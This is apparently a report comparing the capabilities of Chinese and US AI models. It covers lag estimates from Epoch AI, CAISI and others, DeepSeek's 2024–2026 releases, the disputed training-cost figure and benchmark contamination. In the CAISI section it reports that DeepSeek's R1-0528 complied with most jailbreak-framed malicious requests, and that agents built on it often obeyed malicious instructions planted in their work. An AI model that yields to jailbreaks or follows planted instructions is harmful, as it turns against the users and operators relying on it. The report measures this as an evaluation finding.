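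Some analysts draw a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blog post from the week of Kimi K3's release, used this method as well as matching dates. The lines gave a gap of 6.1 months for Kimi K3. A single release affects this estimate less, which is an advantage unless the model really does break the trend.

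The same post distinguishes a backward lag, like those above, from a forward lag, which is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. It projected that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after the model's launch in April 2026. Forward lags are uncertain because they are forecasts, and almost all published lags are backward.

The lag also depends on the date it is measured. On 1 September, the best Chinese and American models in Epoch AI's data were still Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. The score gap had therefore stayed at five points since July, but the lag had grown from 4.4 months to 5.9, only because time had passed. Measuring on the day a Chinese model is released gives the shortest lag, so an average over every day in a period is longer.

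CAISI also matched dates, and found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier. In that time, the American frontier advanced by roughly 460 points, the gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. The stated margin of error of 28 points therefore equals only about two weeks of progress. Chance variation in the results explains very little of the disagreement between CAISI's estimate of eight months and other estimates.

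### Why Epoch reports eight points as four months

Epoch AI estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average eight ECI points and four months behind the best closed ones. This seems inconsistent with its finding that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, the frontier takes almost seven months to advance eight points.

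Most of the difference comes from a rule about ties. For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculates the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark scores. If the open-weight model beats an earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch AI treats it as having caught up.

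That standard is generous, because an open-weight model can lose to an earlier leader in 95 recalculations out of 100 and still count as its equal. Under a stricter rule, which requires a higher central estimate, Epoch AI gets a gap of six months instead of four. The remaining month or so is unsurprising, because the 14 points a year are an average over nearly two years, and releases within any five months come at irregular intervals. The eight points are also uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

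Kimi K3 is an example of this effect. It scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, well within the uncertainty of either score, so the generous rule would very probably count the two as level. GPT-5.4 Pro led until 23 April, so the lag on Kimi K3's release day would then be 2.8 months. A strict comparison gives at least 4.4 months.

Under this rule, the less certain the scores are, the more of the earlier leading models an open-weight model can plausibly match, and the shorter its measured lag. Poorer data would therefore make China look closer to the United States. Epoch AI's four months is best read as the shortest lag consistent with the data, and six months as the better single estimate. Even six months may be too low, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies hold back some of their strongest closed models.

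The number of months a point represents also depends on how fast the frontier advances. Before reasoning models, it advanced by six points a year, so a gap of eight points would have meant a lag of 16 months. The frontier has since sped up, so Chinese models can stay equally far behind in points while their lag in months falls by more than half.

### The estimates side by side

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gives the standings in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on 1 September. Closed models held the first four places and open-weight models the next four. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader.

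Mozilla also calculated a lag from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones could. The task length for closed models was doubling every five and a half months, so the open-weight models were 4.4 months behind. This is a useful check because it uses hours of human work instead of an abstract scale.

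In the newest estimate, from 3 December, Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) counted the days since closed models had first reached the scores of the best open-weight ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

| Source | Date or period | What it compares | Gap |
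|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Chinese and US models, ECI | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 3 months; 7 points |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 months (6 under the strict rule); 8 points |
| Stanford, in Fortune | March 2026 | Top US and Chinese models, Arena votes | 39 rating points ("2.7%") |
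| CAISI | May 2026 | V4-Pro and US models, 16 benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, 15 benchmarks | Level with GPT-5.2, about 6 months older |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | Chinese and US models, apparently on LiveBench | 6% |
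| Mozilla | 1 September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI and task length | 5 points; 4.4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | After September 2026 release | Chinese and US models | About 3% |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

Much of the spread comes from the units used to report the gap rather than the models. A lead of 39 Arena points, a 6 per cent difference in test scores and a lag of several months could all describe the same two models. The gap looks smaller as a percentage than in months, so a writer can reassure or alarm readers by choosing between accurately quoted figures.

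Some estimates also compare different groups. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for open-weight models and seven months for Chinese models over nearly the same years. In its comparison of the two countries, Epoch AI says the gaps closely resemble each other because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight. But the leading open-weight models were not always Chinese. In July 2024, the best one was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American model that scored several points higher than any Chinese model. Its release shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese lag.

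Epoch AI's rules for ties also differ. When it compares countries, it counts two models as tied only if they are within one ECI point of each other, which equals less than a month of progress at the current pace. Its 2026 rule for open-weight models is looser. The seven-month and four-month gaps therefore do not show that China caught up by three months between 2025 and 2026.

Once these differences are accounted for, CAISI and Epoch AI agree fairly well. Epoch AI gives V4-Pro 149.2 points, just below GPT-5's 150, which is also where CAISI put it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, and Epoch AI rates it a point below GPT-5.2. Matching dates on the ECI therefore gives a lag of nearly seven months, while CAISI's comparison implies about six. This agreement is reassuring because Epoch AI, unlike CAISI, does not belong to a government with an interest in the answer.

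CAISI and Epoch AI differ on which Chinese model was best in the spring. CAISI called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4-Pro, almost two points higher. If Epoch AI is right, China was about five months behind in late April, not eight. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the scores are too close to show which is stronger. Still, the estimate of a country's lag can depend heavily on one model, and a tester who misses the strongest one will overstate the lag.

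DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro lags by three to six months, which conflicts with CAISI's estimate even though both cover the same model at the same time. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4-Pro looks about as good as American models that were two months old. It falls further behind on tests that the report left out, some of them private. *How far behind are open models* similarly finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

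The sharpest disagreement is between the two indexes that rated Kimi K3. Using the same model, week and method of matching dates, scaling01 calculated a gap of less than two months from Artificial Analysis's index and about five months from the ECI. The post used its own provisional ECI score, but Epoch AI's later figure falls between the same two American models. If the trends of July 2026 continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on Artificial Analysis's index in late 2027 but never catch up on the ECI. Both forecasts rest on few releases, so neither deserves much confidence.

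The indexes differ because they give weight to different abilities. By the blogger's count, short programming jobs and agent tasks (many-step work done with software tools) make up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis's index. The ECI has no hand-set weights and draws more on hard problems, such as the research-level mathematics of FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 scored below even GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. Both results can be right. In mid-2026, the best Chinese model was probably within two months of the best American ones at everyday paid work and about five months behind across a broader and harder range of tests.

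The lag also varies by subject within a single evaluation. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only about four months behind on cyber tasks, where it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Officials concerned about hacking therefore need a different estimate from those concerned about scientific research.

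## The DeepSeek releases of 2024 and 2025

DeepSeek's early releases are the best available test of whether public information gives warning of advances in AI. Between May 2024 and January 2025, the company released three models and a preview of a reasoning model. Its publications showed that a Chinese developer was approaching the best American models at low cost. Yet investors reacted as if this were new information on 27 January 2025, when American technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value.

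### What anyone could have read by 20 January

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. In May 2024 it released V2, an open-weight model that tried out two ways of saving computing power. One is a "mixture of experts", in which the model contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each word. The other compresses the record a model keeps of the text it has read so far. According to Epoch AI, a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 that same month, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Chinese models still scored well below the best American ones, and V2 was notable more for how little computing power it used than for its rank.

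The next release was a clearer warning. OpenAI had launched its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview on its website, announced that it matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and promised open models "soon". Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* noted that the company had not yet shared a model card, detailed benchmarks or a full account of its training, but anyone could send the model 50 messages a day for free.

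In *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a forum thread from that month, one user found R1-Lite level with o1-preview in school competition mathematics, so DeepSeek had probably not just trained for the test. The same user found R1-Lite worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story, and guessed from the free messages that DeepSeek had found a much cheaper way to run such a model. In *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, R1-Lite was slightly ahead of o1-preview in contest programming, with a rating of 1,450 against 1,428, but behind in graduate-level science, practical coding and logic puzzles.

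One of DeepSeek's own results mattered more than these rankings because it showed that R1-Lite gave better answers when it reasoned for longer, an ability that had set o1-preview apart. R1-Lite solved 21 per cent of the AIME problems when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, and 66.7 per cent when it used more than 100,000. The trade publication SiliconANGLE ran *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek’s newest model surpasses OpenAI’s o1 in ‘reasoning’ tasks* (2024) the same evening.

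DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, along with its weights and a paper. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters and says it uses 37 billion of them for each token. V3 scored 75.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 59.1 per cent on GPQA. DeepSeek called it comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but acknowledged that it trailed both on factual questions in English and was slightly behind Claude in software engineering.

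That comparison has held up. When Cloutier, Kan and colleagues retested old models for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5 on a combined scale. The V3 report also disclosed that DeepSeek had used "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models" to teach V3 to reason. By the end of December, a careful reader therefore knew that R1-Lite's successor existed and was good enough to train other models.

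DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, again with its weights and a paper. *On DeepSeek’s r1*, a review that month by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, rated it slightly below OpenAI's full o1 and further below o1 Pro. OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025.

### Why public facts came as a surprise

The markets did not react until Monday 27 January, when R1 had been out for seven days, V3 for 32 and R1-Lite for 68. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by 17 per cent that day, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the total loss among American technology shares at $1 trillion.

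Tim Fist (2025) of the Institute for Progress, an American research group, told a House subcommittee in April that DeepSeek's research had been public and its reliance on American chips well known, yet its impact had "caught Washington off guard". Fist blamed a lack of technical staff, which left nobody in government able to test a foreign model quickly. Officials therefore had to rely at first on DeepSeek's own account of its model's abilities. Washington had also been surprised in 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than expected. Fist proposed a team that would use research papers, code and other clues to predict the abilities of foreign models before their release.

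A shortage of government experts cannot explain how the markets reacted to DeepSeek, since large investment funds can afford to test models themselves, though apparently few did. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was amazed that hours after DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, nobody seemed to have run a full set of tests on it, even though the first version had set off a "trillion dollar selloff". Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* and adds that such tests are cheap by a hedge fund's standards.

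Assumptions about export controls may also have mattered. The United States had restricted sales of its best chips to China, and many people expected this to hold Chinese developers back. In GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that regulators had failed to foresee how technology would develop. Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University argued that the controls had pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. V2's design was early evidence for this, but people confident in the controls had little reason to look at it.

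Gul points to the structure of the Chinese industry, in which dozens of companies train capable models, including a food-delivery firm and a phone maker. In the United States, three companies compete for the lead. Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of DeepSeek. Its papers were free to read, but an analyst would have had to know that they were worth reading over those of a dozen other companies.

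Mowshowitz thinks a good model caused a panic because of how it was presented. DeepSeek launched a free, well-designed app that showed users the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's did not. People tried it on the things it did best. It also arrived just before several American releases, so DeepSeek looked stronger against its competitors that week than it did two weeks later. Many people were also ready to believe that China had caught up, including some who welcomed the idea and some who wanted a tougher policy towards Beijing.

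*DeepSeek and the not so Sputnik moment* (Malik, 2025) similarly argues that comparing R1 to Sputnik reveals more about American anxieties than about DeepSeek. Fist rejects the comparison on technical grounds, arguing that Sputnik was a leap ahead, whereas DeepSeek's best work matched American models from mid-2024 and relied on American chips.

These explanations are compatible, and none requires the public record to have been wrong. The record was accurate enough, but few people both read it and could judge it. Mowshowitz notes that Nvidia's shares rose by about 4 per cent when DeepSeek released its improved R1 in May, which suggests that the January fall was also an overreaction.

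### The $5.6 million figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, a figure that did much to cause the alarm because it was far below what American companies were known to spend. DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run to train the model and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
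|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, to make the model useful and teach it to reason | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

This total covers one successful run. The report states in the same paragraph that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* pointed out that DeepSeek had not rented the machines, so the rental price was hypothetical. The figure was also for V3, not R1, the model that had captured the public's attention.

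Mowshowitz says the usual mistake is to compare the cost of V3's final training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared total spending in an essay that January. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he wrote that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not so different from that of American AI developers.

The $5.6 million figure continued to appear in academic surveys after these corrections. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares it with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with about $100 million for GPT-4o and attributes it to the updated V3 of March 2025, though DeepSeek had calculated it for the December 2024 version. Neither passage mentions the costs DeepSeek excluded from the figure.

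The comparison with GPT-4 is also flawed because V3 came out 21 months later, and training had become cheaper for everyone in the meantime. Fist cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by about three quarters each year. Over 21 months, that would reduce $50 million to $100 million to roughly $4 million to $9 million. DeepSeek's figure is about what this trend predicts for a model as good as GPT-4, although V3 was better.

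DeepSeek does not seem to have misreported how much computing it used for training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes an independent estimate based on the size of the model and the amount of training text, and arrives at 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million reported. It puts the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, mainly because it assumes cheaper computing. Honest cost estimates can therefore differ this much even when they assume nearly the same amount of computing.

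Chip hours allow a fairer comparison, and V3 still does well. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used 30.84 million chip hours, 11 times as many as V3, on more powerful chips and performed no better. In the passage of his essay that Willison quotes, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". He therefore called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

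Whether that is right depends on how many tens of millions Anthropic spent. Fist estimates that V3 cost a tenth as much as equivalent American models developed eight months earlier. The trend would have cut costs by a factor of only about 2.5 over eight months, so on Fist's estimate V3 cost about a quarter of what the trend implied. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, since he headed a competitor and argued in the same essay for stricter chip controls.

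DeepSeek disclosed an accurate number and defined it, but readers still compared it with numbers that measured something else. Formal declarations would have the same problem if governments reported the "training cost" of their models without first agreeing on which runs to count, what price to use for computing, and whether to include research. Governments that reported chip hours would also need to specify which chips they meant.

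### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

Fist had suggested NIST as a home for a team that could test foreign models. On 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1's release, CAISI published its first large evaluation of DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1, the May update called R1-0528, and V3.1, released on 21 August. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and some that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself. The results therefore describe the models and not DeepSeek's app.

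NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, lists scores on eight of the benchmarks for all of these models except GPT-5-mini. The scores on six of those benchmarks appear here as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
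| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" in which American AI "dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That is a fair description of the hacking tests, where V3.1 scored about 30 points below the best American model, but on MMLU-Pro the gap was about one point. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics, and beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on four of these six tests. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic came out ahead in every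 test, whereas CAISI had claimed only that the best American model won on almost every benchmark.

The table also helps settle an earlier dispute over R1-0528's score on GPQA. DeepSeek had reported 81 per cent, while Epoch AI measured 76. Mowshowitz was inclined to believe Epoch AI because companies can choose how to present their own models. CAISI, a US government office with no reason to flatter DeepSeek, measured 81.3 per cent, which confirms the company's figure.

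Much of the evaluation was not about capability. NIST reported that

- R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common "jailbreaking" technique, which tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models,
- agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work,
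- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives,
- one American model cost 35 per cent less than V3.1 on average for similar performance.

The American model in the cost comparison was GPT-5-mini, according to Ticong. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* noted CAISI's warnings that the findings were preliminary and that comparing these two models had limitations. Lutnick's statement did not include these warnings.

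In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called CAISI's evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford, who makes AI models without safety restrictions, had three main complaints. The first was that CAISI blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights at home, which sends no data anywhere. CAISI had found no hidden malicious code in the weights, but it counted their downloads while warning about national security. Hartford also thought the comparisons were unfair because CAISI left out open models such as Llama and Mistral and older American models, which might have been just as easy to misuse. The third complaint was that nobody outside CAISI could check its private benchmarks.

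The complaint about the app is a fair criticism of the publicity around the evaluation, but a less fair one of the tests, because CAISI ran the weights locally. The complaint about comparisons is partly mistaken, because gpt-oss is an open-weight model. Still, one such model is too few to show whether weak safeguards are specific to Chinese models or common among open models. The complaint about private benchmarks does not apply to most of the capability tests in the table, which are public and which others can repeat. The charge of bias is also harder to make against NIST's later report on V4-Pro, because its benchmarks were fixed in advance.

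Other readers took the findings much as Lutnick had. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, concluded that the United States appeared to be winning for now. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) predicted that the report would help members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

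The evaluation was also out of date when it appeared, because DeepSeek had released an experimental version of V3.2 the day before. Epoch AI later scored that version six points above V3.1, a gap equal to about five months of frontier progress at the pace of the time. CAISI could hardly have tested the new model within a day, but even a careful government assessment can fall behind the public record this quickly.

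### How far behind each release was

Epoch AI's index measures the 2025 releases on a common scale. Each lag below starts at the release of the latest leading American model that the DeepSeek model matched, using the index's one-point rule for ties.

| DeepSeek model | Release | What DeepSeek published | ECI | Best US model at the time | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January | Weights, paper | 139.3 | o1 (142.3) | 4 months |
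| R1-0528 | 28 May | Weights; scores shortly afterwards | 141.8 | o3 (146.8) | 5 months |
| V3.1 | 21 August | Weights | 138.5 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 11 months |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September | Weights | 144.7 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 6 months |
| V3.2 | 1 December | Weights, technical report | 144.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 8 months |

R1 was four months behind, measured from the release of o1-mini, the best American model it had surpassed. The full o1, which scored three points higher than R1, had been available to programmers for only five weeks when R1 came out. So those alarmed in January were right that DeepSeek had come close.

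CAISI called V3.1 the best of the three DeepSeek models it tested, but Epoch AI places it below both versions of R1. Epoch AI's score for V3.1 is uncertain by about four points in either direction, so the 11-month figure is weak evidence.

Lags for V3 are harder to compare, because Epoch AI gives the December version and the March update a single score. Amodei wrote that V3 came close to American models "7-10 months older", and Fist said eight months. Both took Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the equivalent, and Fist counted from the reported end of its training. Anthropic released that model in June 2024, about six months before V3, so an outsider counting from release dates would have found a shorter lag. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected that Amodei had mixed up two versions of Claude. Only the October 2024 update, two months older than V3, was clearly better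 than V3 at coding.

Lags varied by subject in 2025 too. When R1-0528 came out, the analyst Peter Wildeford used Epoch AI's tests to estimate that it was four months behind the best American models in mathematics, five in science and 11 in software engineering, according to Mowshowitz. *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported that R1-0528 beat a May version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in contest mathematics and coding but trailed it in science and practical programming. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 started about 12 points behind o1 on a set of reasoning tests. R1-0528 closed that gap eight and a half months after o1-preview appeared, but by then OpenAI had released o3.

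*DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* records that DeepSeek claimed "GPT-5 level performance" for V3.2, less than four months after GPT-5's release. On Epoch AI's index, V3.2 scored five points below GPT-5 and no better than September's experimental version, and was about eight months behind.

DeepSeek had therefore fallen further behind by the end of 2025, but another Chinese company had come about as close as R1 did. Alibaba's Qwen3 update of July 2025 was four months behind by the same rule. Investors paid it little attention, and there was no sell-off like the one in January.

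## Whether public scores measure the gap correctly

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's published scores put V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI's own scores put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Anyone who read only DeepSeek's table would therefore have thought China was much closer to the United States than CAISI did.

### Where V4-Pro keeps up and where it falls behind

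Opus 4.6 is a useful comparison because both testers included it. Anthropic released it eleven weeks before V4-Pro, so the two models should be about equal if DeepSeek's scores measure the gap correctly. *DeepSeek-V4* lists results for both on 21 tests. V4-Pro scores higher on eight and Opus 4.6 on 13, though the margin is less than half a point on three of those 13. The results were less even on CAISI's nine tests, shown here in per cent.

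| Test | Tasks | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 94 | 96 | +2 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 46 | 32 | −14 |
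| PortBench (software) | Private | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 63 | 46 | −17 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string of text. ARC-AGI-2's tasks are semi-private because its owner keeps them off the internet but has to send them to a company's servers to test a closed model.

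V4-Pro is level or ahead in mathematics and science, and well behind on the last three tests. Keeping test tasks secret explains part of this. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of practical computer work, DeepSeek reported 67.9 per cent for V4-Pro and 65.4 for Opus 4.6. PortBench also tests practical work, but uses tasks DeepSeek could not have seen, and V4-Pro trails by 16 points. However, the hacking exercises are public, and V4-Pro does almost as badly on them. NIST's December 2025 results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking were similar. K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by a point on SMT 2025, but scored 40 per cent to GPT-5's 73.5 on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks. Chinese models seem to fall behind both on tasks nobody could have practised and in subjects their developers had not made a priority.

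DeepSeek's internal tests also gave a longer lag than the public ones. *DeepSeek-V4* describes V4-Pro as only slightly worse than the leading closed models on public tests of agent work. On the company's internal tests, V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. But in-house tests can also overstate a model's ability. When DeepSeek had people compare V4-Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks in Chinese, they judged V4-Pro at least as good in 63 per cent of comparisons.

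In a second case, Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 had come out only two months before GLM-5.2. CAISI found the model's overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8, but was slightly ahead on GPQA-Diamond and two of the three mathematics tests.

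### Seventeen benchmarks, eight of them private

Two models are too few to establish a general rule. *How far behind are open models* looks for one across 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, using scores mostly from Epoch AI's collection. It applies date matching to each benchmark separately, setting score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counting the months between the first closed model to reach each threshold and the first open-weight one.

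OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, was the first model to pass several thresholds. DeepSeek's R1 passed some of them 4.3 months later, and each threshold it passed counts as one measurement, dated to R1's release. About 110 such measurements remained after the selection, and the study draws a smoothed trend through them.

The lags of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones come from the most recent part of that trend. The gap was smallest around R1's release and has since grown on both kinds of benchmark. A rerun with only Chinese open-weight models gave almost the same results for the period since July 2024, so the finding applies to the gap between Chinese and American models as well as the gap between open and closed ones.

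A basic limitation of the comparison is that the private and public benchmarks are different tests. All three benchmarks in the study's "reasoning" category are private, and reasoning shows a larger gap than any other category. Chinese models may be weak at that kind of puzzle, or at anything unfamiliar. The researchers favour the benchmarks' secrecy as the explanation but say they have too little data to conclude much about particular subjects. A better experiment would split one benchmark at random, publish half of it, and later compare models' scores on the two halves.

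Several other problems probably make the private gap look too large:

- OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could raise the scores of OpenAI's models.
- American companies receive ARC-AGI's tasks on their own servers whenever someone tests their closed models. For open-weight models, the tasks go to other companies that host them.
- Owners of private benchmarks often avoid Chinese companies' own services in order to protect their questions. The outside hosts they use instead sometimes run a model badly, and the fault can be hard to notice.
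- The first model past a threshold is often a lucky one. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky.

Developers report some of the public benchmark scores themselves. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the researchers had to add five open-weight models by hand from public or self-reported figures. Whenever an open-weight model was the first to cross a threshold on that test, it was one of these five. If developers choose generous settings for their own models, the gap measured on public benchmarks will be too small. An audit of all 17 benchmarks found only six, three private and three public, on which one independent tester had run every model in a comparable way.

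The study also depends on judgment. Few benchmarks cover every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 decided whether an untested one would have crossed a threshold earlier. The researchers overruled it in some cases, always to include a measurement it had excluded. They published the reasons and the data, so a sceptic can redo the selection.

No revised edition of the study has appeared, but the discussion below it suggests how newer data might affect the results. A reader asked how V4-Pro's score of 46 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 would have counted. One of the researchers agreed that it would have produced lags of about five months at some thresholds and eight or nine at others. The study left out CAISI's score because CAISI had run the test differently from the test's owner.

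A later British result conflicts with the study's finding on the trend. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models performed at hacking like closed models released four to seven months earlier (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. V4-Pro fell between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which puts it 5 to 8.5 months behind. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks that take many steps to break into. At least in hacking, then, Chinese models were catching up in 2026 on tests that their developers had not chosen.

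### Contamination and practice

Contamination is hard to avoid because developers train on text from across the internet, where benchmark questions appear in papers, forums and code collections. Repeating the test does not reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer gives it to every tester. CAISI's check on GPQA-Diamond confirmed that V4-Pro scores about 90 per cent, but could not show whether it had memorised the answers.

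Recent questions are a better check. *DeepSeek-V4* includes results on problems from a February 2026 student mathematics contest. V4-Pro solved 95.2 per cent, and the three American models solved between 94.7 and 97.7 per cent. The contest was so close to V4-Pro's release that its problems could hardly have appeared much in the training text. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain V4-Pro's strength at contest mathematics.

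The concern that models have been trained on test problems applies to developers in both countries. The best-documented case of privileged access to a supposedly private test involves an American developer, OpenAI, and the FrontierMath benchmark. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

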